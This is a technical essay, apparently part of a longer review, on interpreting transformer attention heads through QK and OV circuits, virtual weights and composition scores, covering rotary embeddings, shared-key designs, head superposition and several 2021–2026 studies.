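Shlegeris used this competition to construct a task that no set of skip-trigrams can solve. The model has to predict the last letter of four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, from the first three. In a set of skip-trigrams, each earlier letter adds a fixed amount of support for T over F. Call these amounts $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ for A, B, C and D. The first and last strings require $a + c > 0$ and $b + d > 0$, so $a + b + c + d$ must be positive. The middle two require $a + d < 0$ and $b + c < 0$, so the same sum must be negative. The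 direct path can't help, because it depends only on the current token, which is always Q.

A single attention layer with two heads can solve the task. Let head 1 give B a score of 10, C and D a score of 5, and everything else 0. Head 1 raises T relative to F by 4 when it attends fully to C, and lowers T relative to F by 4 when it attends fully to D. Head 2 gives the score of 10 to A instead of B, and has the opposite effects when it attends to C and D. Neither head writes anything when it attends to A, B or Q.

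| Text so far | Head 1 adds to T over F | Head 2 adds to T over F | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C Q | 3.95 | −0.03 | 3.92 | T |
| A D Q | −3.95 | 0.03 | −3.92 | F |
| B C Q | 0.03 | −3.95 | −3.92 | F |
| B D Q | −0.03 | 3.95 | 3.92 | T |

When B is present, head 1 attends almost entirely to it, so the head's other entries have almost no effect. Someone reading the tables one entry at a time would see that B has a high score but no effect on any logit, and would probably ignore it. Shlegeris imagined a head in a language model that suggests related nouns in news articles, but in source code attends to Python keywords and writes nothing. He thought ordinary training could probably find his two-head solution, though he didn't claim that language models contain a head like the one he imagined.

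Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2021 paper, welcomed the example and described it as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared it to molecular biology, where a protein has an affinity for another protein even when a third one blocks them from binding. He knew that skip-trigrams compete for attention but hadn't realised that this could produce such behaviour. He also thought that Shlegeris had read the paper as making a stronger claim than was intended. In the phrase "independent skip-trigram models", "independent" refers to the heads. The paper notes in a footnote that the attention pattern depends on all the earlier tokens.

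Shlegeris is right about the mathematics, and Olah didn't dispute it. The two tables and the softmax together determine what a one-layer attention-only model does with any text, apart from the effects of position and normalisation, but no entry in either table has a fixed effect by itself. It is much less clear how often this matters in trained models. Participants in a Redwood training programme looked into it, and Shlegeris reported only that bigrams and skip-trigrams describe a trained one-layer model "somewhat but not excellently".

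They also disagreed about method. Shlegeris concluded that researchers can't understand a model without reference to the data it runs on, because an entry's effect depends on which competitors tend to appear. Olah is more worried about explanations that hold only on a narrow set of inputs, since safety depends on what a model does with unfamiliar ones. In Anthropic's early days, he studied arithmetic using only arithmetic prompts and found some interesting partial explanations. They failed when he returned to the full training data, where the components were often mainly doing other things. He agreed that data is useful. For instance, only a comparison with real text can identify "keep … in bay" as a bug, because the weights implement it in the same way as "keep … in mind".

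### A QK matrix for every distance

Instead of the position vectors of the 2021 models, most current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls the most common strategy for ordinary multi-head attention and for the grouped version described below. RoPE treats the numbers in a query or key as a series of pairs, each of which is a point in a plane, and rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Write $R_i$ for the rotation at position $i$. Transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, so $R_i^\top R_j = R_{j-i}$, and the score becomes

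$$(R_i W_Q x_i)^\top (R_j W_K x_j) = x_i^\top \left( W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K \right) x_j.$$

The attention score now depends on the two positions only through the distance between them. So the head has a family of QK matrices, $W_Q^\top R_\delta W_K$, one for each distance $\delta$, rather than a single matrix. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write the QK circuit of their model in this form.

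Suppose a head's queries and keys have two numbers each, and RoPE rotates them by 60 degrees per position. If the query and the key are both (1, 0) before rotation, the score is 1 at distance zero, 0.5 one token back, −0.5 two tokens back and −1 three tokens back. The QK circuit therefore needs a separate table over the vocabulary for each distance, though the QK matrix for each distance still has rank at most $d_{head}$.

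The family is often simpler than this suggests, because the pairs rotate at different speeds. Pair $\ell$ (counting from zero) turns by $b^{-2\ell/d}$ radians per token, where $d$ is the length of the query and $b$ is a constant. With $d = 64$ and the common $b = 10{,}000$, the fastest pair turns by 57 degrees per token, and the slowest turns by less than 8 degrees over 1,000 tokens. If a head matches content mainly through its slow pairs, its QK matrix is nearly the same at all moderate distances. Some models also leave part of each query and key unrotated, so *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) splits the score into a sum over rotated pairs, which depends on distance, and a sum over the other coordinates, which doesn't.

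The plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is a good approximation for some heads. It would be useless for a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one, because it leaves out the rotation that lets the head tell that token from the others.

RoPE doesn't affect the OV matrix. Two tokens with the same vector and the same attention weight contribute the same thing, however far they are from the token attending to them. *RoVE* (García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers, 2026) calls the OV circuit "position-blind" for this reason and proposes rotating the values too. The model rotates the value at each position $j$ by $R_j$, averages the rotated values using the attention weights, and rotates the result at position $i$ back by $R_i^{-1}$. This replaces the single OV matrix with the family $W_O R_\delta W_V$, where $\delta = j - i$. In a model with 354 million parameters, this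 raised accuracy on a set of few-shot tasks from 0.166 to 0.186 and lowered perplexity at the training length from 15.64 to 15.52. The gains are modest, but the design shows that a fixed OV matrix is also an architectural choice.

### Shared, normalised and compressed keys

Other changes to attention are meant to save memory. A model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which take up a lot of space for long texts. Designers therefore either compress the keys and values or share them between heads. The table gives the resulting matrices for head $h$, leaving out normalisation.

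| Design | QK matrix | OV matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 models | $W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h$ | $W_O^h W_V^h$ |
| Rotary positions | $W_Q^{h\top} R_\delta W_K^h$ | $W_O^h W_V^h$ |
| Grouped-query attention with rotary positions, group $g$ | $W_Q^{h\top} R_\delta W_K^g$ | $W_O^h W_V^g$ |
| Latent attention, content part | $W_Q^{h\top} U_K^h D$ | $W_O^h U_V^h D$ |
| One shared entry as key and value, with rotary positions | $W_Q^{h\top} R_\delta W_{KV}$ | $W_O^h R_\delta W_{KV}$ |

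Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 use grouped-query attention, as *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes. Each head has its own $W_Q$ and $W_O$, but the heads in a group share $W_K$ and $W_V$. Every head still has a QK and an OV matrix, so the decomposition still applies, but the heads in a group are no longer independent. Four separate heads with 128 dimensions each could read values from up to 512 directions at the attended position, while a group of four reads from at most 128. *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention* (2026) studies OV matrices for which applying the matrix twice gives roughly a multiple of applying it once. If $W_{OV}^h W_{OV}^h = \alpha W_{OV}^h$, and the factors have full rank, then sharing values also forces $W_{OV}^{h'} W_{OV}^h = \alpha W_{OV}^{h'}$ for every other head $h'$ in the group. Finding this second relation for several heads in a group therefore counts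 as a single discovery.

Query–key normalisation, which Qwen3 also uses, is a more serious problem for the QK matrix. The model rescales each query and key to a standard size before taking the dot product. Leaving out learned gains, constants and the rotation, the score is

$$\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\lVert W_Q x_i \rVert\, \lVert W_K x_j \rVert}.$$

The length of the query multiplies all of position $i$'s scores by the same factor, so it only makes the attention pattern sharper or flatter, but the length of a key can change which token gets the most attention. For example, if the query is (1, 0) and the two keys are (2, 0) and (3, 4), the raw scores are 2 and 3, which favour the second token. Dividing by the keys' lengths, 2 and 5, gives 1 and 0.6, which favour the first.

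This undermines the earlier argument that only the product of the query and key weights matters. Most changes to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ that preserve their product still change the lengths of the keys, and therefore the normalised scores. Two heads with identical QK matrices can therefore attend differently. Fully describing the scores also requires $W_Q^\top W_Q$ and $W_K^\top W_K$, which determine the lengths of the queries and keys.

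In multi-head latent attention, another DeepSeek design, a layer compresses the stream at each position into one short vector. All its heads compute their keys and values from this vector, so all the information they receive about the content of an attended position passes through the matrix $D$ in the table. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) tested the compressed vector with probes, which are simple classifiers used to recover information from a vector. The probes recovered entities and parts of speech about as well as from the residual stream, but their accuracy on absolute position was close to chance at every layer measured. In DeepSeek's design, the distance between tokens enters the score through a separate small key with its own rotation, so the content part of the score has a single QK matrix again, as in 2021. *Through the Bottleneck* also found the model's induction heads, which continue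 repeated text, together in one layer, and hypothesizes that the shared compression is the reason.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a design that shares still more, with one stored entry serving as both key and value for all the query heads. The same matrix therefore affects both how much a head attends to a position and what information it takes from there. In the 2021 models, these could depend on completely different directions of the stream. Because the entry carries the keys' rotation, the values also contain information about position. As García-Castellanos and colleagues point out, DeepSeek has to rotate the output back to correct for this, so V4's OV matrix also depends on distance. V4 also compresses the entries of several neighbouring positions into one, so a head can attend to a blend of tokens, which a table with a column for each attended token can't describe. Some of its layers also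 select a subset of entries before computing attention.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also shares its long-range keys and values across layers. Its decoder, the later part of the network, attends to long-range keys computed from the output of the earlier part. A QK matrix in the decoder therefore compares the current position's stream with the attended position's stream at a shallower depth. Attention to nearby tokens still uses each layer's own keys and values.

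In all of these designs, each head still computes attention weights and then a weighted sum, so where a head attends remains distinct from what it moves. But for a current model, it is no longer safe to treat $W_Q^\top W_K$ as the QK matrix without first checking how the model handles position, normalisation and sharing.

### Does one head do one job?

The algebra gives little reason to treat the head as the natural unit of attention, since two heads with the same attention pattern act as a single head of higher rank (see the previous section). The evidence for treating heads as units is that researchers have found many with recognisable roles. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) lists heads that move names, compare numbers, suppress copying and retrieve information from long contexts, but notes that researchers found such roles in contexts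 they had defined in advance. A head that moves names in sentences about John and Mary may do something else in source code.

"Attention head superposition" is the idea that a layer spreads its computations over several heads, much as the residual stream may store features in overlapping directions. Anthropic researchers built a toy model to produce it, using sets of skip-trigrams like "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", which a single head can't represent without side effects. They expected superposition when these patterns outnumbered the heads. But in a simpler version with two heads, one head wrote a prediction for the current token, and the other cancelled it unless the source token was the right one. They judged this to be closer to building a complex feature out of simple ones than to superposition.

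Competition in the softmax gives a model another reason to use heads jointly. In another toy task, a model with two heads had to give a different answer for each pair of signal tokens, regardless of their order. One head attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other used the reverse order. On a text containing 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3 and raises the answers for several pairs that include 3, while the second attends to 4 and raises the answers for pairs that include 4. The pair (3, 4) is the only one whose answer both heads raise. The first head can also rule out any pair containing 2, because it would have attended to 2 if it were there. Neither head computes the answer by itself, but a model with one head can also solve the task if the head has at least four dimensions.

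In both cases a computation uses several heads, but neither case shows a layer performing more computations than it has heads. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term "attention head superposition" for layers that do. This restriction is useful because finding a computation spread across several heads may only mean that a researcher picked the wrong list of tasks.

Olah thinks heads can exhibit superposition, but he expects the most important behaviours to have their own heads if the model has enough capacity. His clearest example was the previous-token head, especially in larger models, though he had only informally checked how such heads behave on many random texts.

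A head may also contain several smaller mechanisms. The singular value decomposition writes a QK matrix as a sum of simple terms, so that the score becomes

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j),$$

with at most 64 terms for a head of 64 dimensions. Each term checks for one direction at the attending position and one at the attended position. The decomposition is sparse if a few terms supply most of the score. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that in a toy model this happened only when the text contained at least one of the relevant pairs of features. In Pythia, the decomposition generally became sparser during training for the heads in the model's circuit for indirect object identification. This is what one would expect if a head held several detectors and used only a few at a time. But the method takes one head's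 matrix at a time, so it can't find a mechanism that spans several.

### Previous-token attention across heads

Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into a sum of rank-one pieces, rather than starting from attention heads. Each piece reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. They trained the pieces so that they add up to the original weights and only a few matter for any given input. The model's output also has to stay about the same when any combination of the other pieces is removed, including combinations that an adversarial search picks to change the output most.

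Transformers usually store the query weights of all the heads in a layer as one tall matrix, so one piece can cover every head. A piece $c$ of the query weights reads the direction $V_{Q,c}$ and gives head $h$ the query $U^h_{Q,c}$. Multiplying out the query and key pieces gives

$$W^h_{QK,\delta} = \sum_{c,\,c'} V_{Q,c} \left( U_{Q,c}^{h\top} R_\delta\, U^h_{K,c'} \right) V_{K,c'}^\top.$$

Each term is the interaction of one query piece with one key piece in one head at one distance. Layer 1 of the model has 15 active query pieces and 48 active key pieces, so 15 × 48 = 720 interactions make up the scores of all its heads.

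One head in the layer puts around 60% of its attention on the previous token, and most researchers would call it a previous-token head. Other heads in the layer also attend to that token a good deal. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to a single pair of pieces. The query piece matters on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%. In several heads, the two interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at long ones. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece made no distinguishable difference.

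They then tested whether the heads move the same information. The directions that the heads' OV matrices read from mostly overlap no more than those of random matrices would. The effect is weak, but it suggests that the layer uses several heads because one head couldn't carry forward enough of the previous token's vector.

In a second behaviour, the same query piece interacts with a key piece that responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, so that heads attend back to the last boundary in the text. Some heads do this over a few tokens, and one does it over many. In a third behaviour, a query piece that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" interacts with two key pieces that respond to words such as "it" and "there", which lets the model detect phrases like "there is". These interactions are strongest in one head, weaker in a second and almost absent elsewhere, so computations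 in the same layer can differ in how many heads they spread over.

These results are evidence against the idea that previous-token attention belongs to one head, but they are not decisive. As Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge, finding a piece with weights in several heads is weak evidence, since nothing in the method encourages a piece to stay inside one. The removal experiment is stronger evidence, but each head might still have its own previous-token mechanism that happens to read the same direction of the stream. A method that minimizes the number of pieces would tend to merge these mechanisms into one, and removing that piece would disable all of them. The model is also tiny by current standards, and Olah's claim was mainly about larger ones. Repeating the removal experiment on a model with dozens of heads per layer would be a fairer test of that claim.

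### How much a single matrix can reveal

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, argue against inferring a network's algorithm from one of its parts. They studied models trained on bounded Dyck languages, which are sequences of correctly matched brackets of several types with a limit on nesting depth. After "[", for example, a closing square bracket is allowed but a closing round one isn't. To predict correctly, a model has to know which brackets are still open. The obvious guess is that it attends to the most recent bracket still open, as a program would check the top of a stack.

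Wen and colleagues analysed a transformer with two layers and assumed that the first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and depth. Their argument borrows from the pumping lemma, a result about formal languages. Inserting a matched pair such as "( )" into a text must not change the correct prediction at the end, however many pairs one inserts. So the contributions of the two brackets to the second layer's output have to cancel. If $s$ stands for a bracket's attention score and $v$ for the vector that the head moves from it, the condition is roughly

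$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}\, v_{\text{open}} + e^{s_{\text{close}}}\, v_{\text{close}} = 0.$$

The pair also changes the softmax's total, but this only rescales the whole sum. A second theorem shows that a model that approximately solves the task must approximately satisfy the condition.

Very different models can meet this condition. If the two scores are equal, the two vectors must be exact opposites. If the closing bracket's score is higher by 0.69, it gets twice the weight, so its vector must be half as long. The prediction is correct in either case. Wen and colleagues proved that even uniform attention is enough, so the QK matrix can be zero, with all the information about brackets in the other weights. A layer's attention pattern can also be nearly random without harming the model's predictions.

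They also checked whether ordinary training reaches such varied solutions by training models that differed only in their random starting points and measuring how much the attention patterns varied between models. The average variation was 2.20 in one version of the experiment and 2.27 in another, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns, so the trained models varied nearly 80% as much as random patterns do. A researcher who found a stack-like attention pattern in one model would therefore be wrong to conclude that the task requires it.

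Another theorem, not limited to brackets, shows that for any small transformer, a sufficiently large random one can, with high probability, closely approximate it after the right weights are deleted. Two networks that do quite different things can therefore come from the same random matrices, so the values in any one matrix are a poor guide to what the whole network does. The theorem shows that such networks exist. Training doesn't produce networks by deleting weights from a random one, though, so the theorem is weaker evidence about trained models than the bracket experiments are.

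It is uncertain how far the bracket results carry over to language models. Many different weight settings let a small transformer handle a bounded Dyck language equally well. Modelling text requires much more of each head, which may narrow the choice. Some behaviours do recur across language models, and Bushnaq and colleagues think that probably every one implements previous-token attention. But different matrices can produce the same behaviour, and nobody has shown that language models satisfy anything as neat as the balance condition.

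The balance condition links a head's scores to the vectors it moves, so someone who studied only the QK matrix or only the OV matrix would miss it, but someone who studied both could find it. In Shlegeris's letter task, too, a high score for B makes sense only once one knows that the head writes nothing there. The result of Wen and colleagues is therefore a strong objection to inferring an algorithm from an attention pattern, but a much weaker one to the 2021 method, which uses the two matrices together.

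## Virtual weights and the composition of heads

The QK and OV matrices describe one head at a time. To describe how one component affects another, we need to follow what the first writes to the residual stream until the second reads it. If an earlier layer writes with output weights $W_O^1$ and a later layer reads with input weights $W_I^2$, the direct connection between them is the product

$$W_I^2\, W_O^1.$$

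Elhage and colleagues call the entries of this product virtual weights. They work like the weights of a direct connection between the two layers, although the model never stores or computes the product. Any two layers have virtual weights, however many layers lie between them. Rotating the stream leaves the virtual weights unchanged because the rotation cancels in the product.

Suppose the stream has two coordinates and an early neuron adds (1, 1) when its activation is 1. A later neuron with input weights (2, 0) receives 2·1 + 0·1 = 2, so the virtual weight between them is 2. Another later neuron has input weights (1, −1). The virtual weight between the early neuron and this one is 1·1 + (−1)·1 = 0, so the early neuron can't affect it directly.

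Suppose a layer between these two neurons contains a neuron that reads the first coordinate and, for an input of 1, adds (−1, −1). The stream then returns to (0, 0) before the neuron with weights (2, 0) reads it. The virtual weight is still 2, because neither matrix in the product has changed. The early neuron has a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of −2 through the middle layer, so its total effect is zero. Layers that delete information would produce this pattern, and someone who relied on the virtual weight alone would wrongly expect the early neuron to affect the later one.

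A virtual weight can also be misleading because it is calculated from parameters alone, so it contains no information about how often two components are active together. If the early neuron is active only on French text and the later neuron's output matters only in source code, the connection is present in the weights, but hardly any input uses it.

### Why the products stop at MLP layers

The indirect effect of −2 was easy to calculate because the middle neuron passed its input on unchanged. If it instead computed $\max(0, x-1)$, where $x$ is the first coordinate, the indirect route would contribute 0, −2 or −4 when the early neuron's activation is 1, 2 or 3. Multiplying the weights along the route would incorrectly give −2, −4 and −6, and no other fixed weight would be right for all three activations. GeLU is an obstacle to path expansion for the same reason, so a chain of virtual weights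 has to stop at each MLP neuron and start again on the other side.

Attention heads allow longer chains, provided the attention pattern is held fixed. In a model with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer, and leaving out normalisation, the inputs to the MLP neurons at position $i$ are

$$W_I W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij} \left( W_I W_{OV}^h W_E \right) t_j.$$

The first matrix gives the effect of each token on the neurons at its own position. The second gives the effect of a token on the neurons at any position where head $h$ attends to it. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a convolution. In an image network, a convolution gives a neuron a separate set of weights for each relative position. Here the neuron has a separate set for each head, and the attention pattern takes the place of relative position. If every head always attended at a fixed distance, the formula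 would be an ordinary convolution over the text.

### Three ways for one head to affect another

A head reads the stream to make its queries, keys and values, so an earlier head can affect it in three ways. In each case the earlier head $h_1$ writes with its OV matrix. The kinds of composition differ in whether the later head $h_2$ reads with its query, key or value weights.

| Kind | What the earlier head changes | Product of matrices |
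|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | the later head's queries | $W_{QK}^{h_2\top} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ |
| K-composition | the later head's keys | $W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ |
| V-composition | the later head's values | $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ |

The head in the earlier example of a QK matrix had $W_Q = (1, 0, 1)$ and $W_K = (0, 1, 0)$. With $x_i = (1, 1, 2)$ and $x_j = (0, 2, 1)$, the query was 3, the key was 2 and the score was 6. Suppose an earlier head now adds (1, 3, 0) at both positions. The query rises to 4 and the key to 5, so the score is 20. It splits into four parts:

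$$(3 + 1)(2 + 3) = 6 + 9 + 2 + 3.$$

The 6 doesn't involve the earlier head. The 9 comes from that head's effect on the key (K-composition), and the 2 comes from its effect on the query (Q-composition). The 3 depends on both effects. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) proves that this last kind of term, once normalised for the size of the matrices, can't exceed either of the one-sided connections, so it doesn't need its own category.

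Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and the softmax makes that change nonlinear. V-composition changes what the later head moves, which is much simpler. If the attention patterns are fixed and the stream before the first head is $X$, the later head's output is

$$W_{OV}^{h_2}\left(X + W_{OV}^{h_1} X A^{h_1\top}\right)A^{h_2\top} = W_{OV}^{h_2} X A^{h_2\top} + W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} X \left(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}\right)^\top.$$

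The second term has the same form as the output of a single head, with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head.

Take two heads that mostly attend to the previous token. On a text of four tokens, the later head at position 4 puts 0.9 of its attention on position 3 and 0.1 on position 2. The earlier head at position 3 puts 0.8 on position 2 and 0.2 on its own position, and at position 2 it puts 0.8 on position 1 and 0.2 on its own. The virtual head at position 4 then has these weights:

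| Attended position | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1·0.8 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.9·0.8 + 0.1·0.2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.9·0.2 | 0.18 |

A virtual head formed from two previous-token heads mainly attends two tokens back, which neither head does alone. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two back, and they suggested that virtual heads might already provide any useful information from that position. A virtual head could also attend to something more abstract, such as the subject of the previous clause.

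The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small allow 9,504 virtual heads made from two heads and 380,160 made from three. Elhage and colleagues thought virtual heads might suit small jobs, like carrying forward whether a text is in the past tense, for which a whole 64-dimensional head seems wasteful. But these counts follow from the architecture and don't show whether any of the virtual heads are useful.

### The composition score

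A product of two 768 × 768 matrices is too large to inspect for every pair of heads, so Elhage and colleagues reduced it to one number. The Frobenius norm of a matrix, written $\lVert M \rVert_F$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For K-composition, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F},$$

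and the other two scores use the other products in the table above. Dividing by the separate norms removes the overall size of the weights. In the example with two neurons, the reader (2, 0) and the writer (1, 1) have a score of $2/(2\sqrt{2}) = 0.71$, the cosine of the 45-degree angle between them. Doubling the reader's weights would double the virtual weight but leave the score at 0.71.

Two unrelated matrices still overlap somewhat, so the score needs a baseline. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. Wang derived an exact baseline for the squared score, which averages $1/d_{model}$ when one component's directions are rotated at random relative to the other's. This is because the squared cosines between a direction and all $d_{model}$ axes add up to one. For a stream of 768 dimensions, the baseline is $1/768$, which corresponds to a score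 of about 0.036 after taking the square root.

A score of 0.1 between two heads can be a strong connection, even though the maximum is 1. The squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines between the directions one head writes and the directions the other reads. If two heads use exactly the same 64 directions and spread their weight evenly over them, the squared score is only 1/64 and the score is 0.125. The score is 1 only if both components use the same single direction. The score also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the earlier head raises or lowers an attention score.

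### A bug and a corrected figure

Elhage and colleagues first reported that the only significant kind of composition in their two-layer model was K-composition between a single first-layer head and some of the second-layer heads. They wrote that most heads weren't involved in any substantive composition. Chris Olah later published a correction. The library the group had written to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices contained an error that affected the figure behind this claim.

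The library used the same shortcut as the eigenvalue test for copying, calculating whichever of $AB$ and $BA$ is smaller. This is valid for nonzero eigenvalues and for the trace (the sum of the diagonal), but someone had also applied it to the Frobenius norm, for which it is wrong. Let

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad BA = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

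Both products have trace 0 and no nonzero eigenvalues, but the norm of $AB$ is 1 and the norm of $BA$ is 0.

The mistaken calculation for K-composition moved some matrices from one end of the product to the other. This put the later head's query weights next to the earlier head's value weights, so the result also depended on whether the two read from the same directions. The query weights of induction heads do read from the same directions as the value weights of the previous-token heads that feed them, so the mistaken score picked out that connection and filtered out most others.

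In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head was as important as before, but there was more composition elsewhere. Mainly, two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Olah noted that this agreed with the paper's earlier report that induction heads in other models often use more than the minimal mechanism. The correction left the central finding intact but removed much of the support for the claim that most heads work alone.

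### Removing the virtual heads

Even if every virtual head is weak, thousands of them could matter together. Elhage and colleagues tested this by removing them all at once. Because a virtual head is only a term in the expanded equations and has no activation to set to zero, they ran the model several times and controlled what each head could read.

The first run recorded the attention patterns, and every later run reused them. In the second run, the researchers saved each head's output without adding it to the stream, so the logits came from the direct path alone and each saved output depended only on the embeddings. In the third run, they added these saved outputs to the stream, which gave the direct path plus the contribution of each head by itself. The second-layer heads now read a stream that contained the first layer's outputs, so their new outputs included the paths through two heads.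 Using the new outputs in a fourth run restored the complete two-layer model. The fall in loss between the third and fourth runs measures the total contribution of the virtual heads.

The effect of the virtual heads was small. Among the terms that pass through one head, those in the second layer mattered more than those in the first. The bug doesn't affect this experiment, which measures loss and doesn't use composition scores. The experiment tests only V-composition, because the researchers kept the original attention patterns and so the effects of Q- and K-composition were present in every run. Elhage and colleagues speculated that virtual heads might be much more important in larger models, but this experiment can't test that.

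### Mapping every connection in a model

Elhage and colleagues scored the heads of a small model. Wang applied the same score, under the name "coupling coefficient", to every possible connection between heads, individual neurons, embeddings and the unembedding in seven models. The largest, Pythia-6.9B, has 130 billion of these connections. The calculation took 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card, because the products can be rearranged so that almost all the matrices are only as wide as a head. This includes swapping the order of multiplication inside a trace, where doing so does not change the result.

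Wang compared each pair of heads with a baseline obtained by randomly rotating one head relative to the other. The table gives, for four of the models, the share of pairs at least two standard deviations above or below that baseline.

| Model | K-composition: above / below | Q-composition: above / below | V-composition: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
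| GPT-2 Large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| Pythia-160M | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

Before training, only 2–3% of pairs were that far from the baseline in either direction. In the two Pythia models that Wang followed through training, scores above chance appeared within the first thousand steps, while scores below chance appeared only between steps 1,000 and 4,000. The low V-composition scores agree with the 2021 ablation and extend the pattern to models with MLP layers. Still, a quarter of the pairs in GPT-2 Small score above chance for V-composition, so virtual heads may matter there. Wang considers it an open question why so many scores are low.

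The K- and Q-composition figures for Pythia should be interpreted with some caution. Pythia's heads use rotary position embeddings, but Wang's formula multiplies the query and key weights without the rotation, so it is exact only when the query and key are at the same position.

A random rotation is also a weak standard. Trained heads all work with the same embeddings and tend to use some of the same directions, so a pair can score higher than a random rotation without being unusual among trained heads. By this standard, nearly half of GPT-2 Small's possible head connections would count. Wang therefore selected connections by comparing each score with the scores of similar pairs in the same model, separated by the same number of layers, with an expected false discovery rate of 5%. This left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections.

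Wang used a standard network-clustering algorithm to divide the heads into five groups based on these connections. One group of 30 contained all five heads that Wang had separately identified as induction heads by their behaviour. Wang then gave the model random tokens followed by an exact copy of them and measured how much its predictions improved on the copy. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of the improvement. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, and fixing random sets of 30 heads, with as many in each layer as the group had, removed a median of 1.9%.

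This is good evidence that a map made only from weights can identify heads that work together. But the experiment removes heads rather than connections, so it doesn't show that any particular selected connection carries information. Wang states that the map shows which heads could communicate, and that measuring what they do communicate requires running the model. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) does this for GPT-2, tracing the features that the model's heads use to communicate on the "John and Mary" task, and finds details of redundant paths that earlier studies of the task had missed.

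The neuron results come a little closer to measuring use. Of the 623 million pairs of neurons in GPT-2 Small, 2,066 have a score of at least 0.5, while none would be expected by chance. On ordinary text, the activations of such pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Two neurons can also be correlated because they respond to the same input, so this doesn't prove that one drives the other.

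Wang combined the scores of all heads with information about position to find two directions in the stream. In Wang's most striking result, removing these directions destroyed 82–96% of the copying improvement in six models. But in the three Pythia models, removing them also raised the loss on ordinary text by more than 8. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. These models could barely predict anything after the removal, so their failure to copy is weak evidence of what the two directions do. The result is more informative in GPT-2 Small and Large, where the loss rose by 1.6 and 1.3, although that is serious damage too.

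### Virtual weights between learned features

The MLP layers remained the main obstacle to tracing longer routes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) avoided this obstacle by replacing those layers with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the output of MLP layers using units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can recognise. In this transcoder, each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

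A feature still has a nonlinear activation. But once the researchers fix the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values for one prompt, every route from one feature to the next is linear. The virtual weight $w_{s \to t}$ from a source feature to a target feature is the sum over all these routes, through skip connections and OV matrices. Multiplying it by the source's activation gives the source's contribution to the target:

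$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

If a source has an activation of 3 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to the target, it adds 1.5 to the target's input. These contributions are the edges of what Ameisen and colleagues call an attribution graph, which shows how a model arrived at one prediction. They use "virtual weight" slightly differently from its 2021 meaning, which was a product of learned weights that stayed the same for every input. Their version also includes the attention weights from one prompt, so only the part that passes directly along the residual stream stays the same across prompts.

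The graph solves the problem of unused connections, since an inactive feature contributes nothing. It also helps with indirect effects, because one can add up one feature's influence on another over routes of any length. When the researchers removed features from the original model, this total influence predicted the effect on the output better than direct edges did. For effects between features, the rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72.

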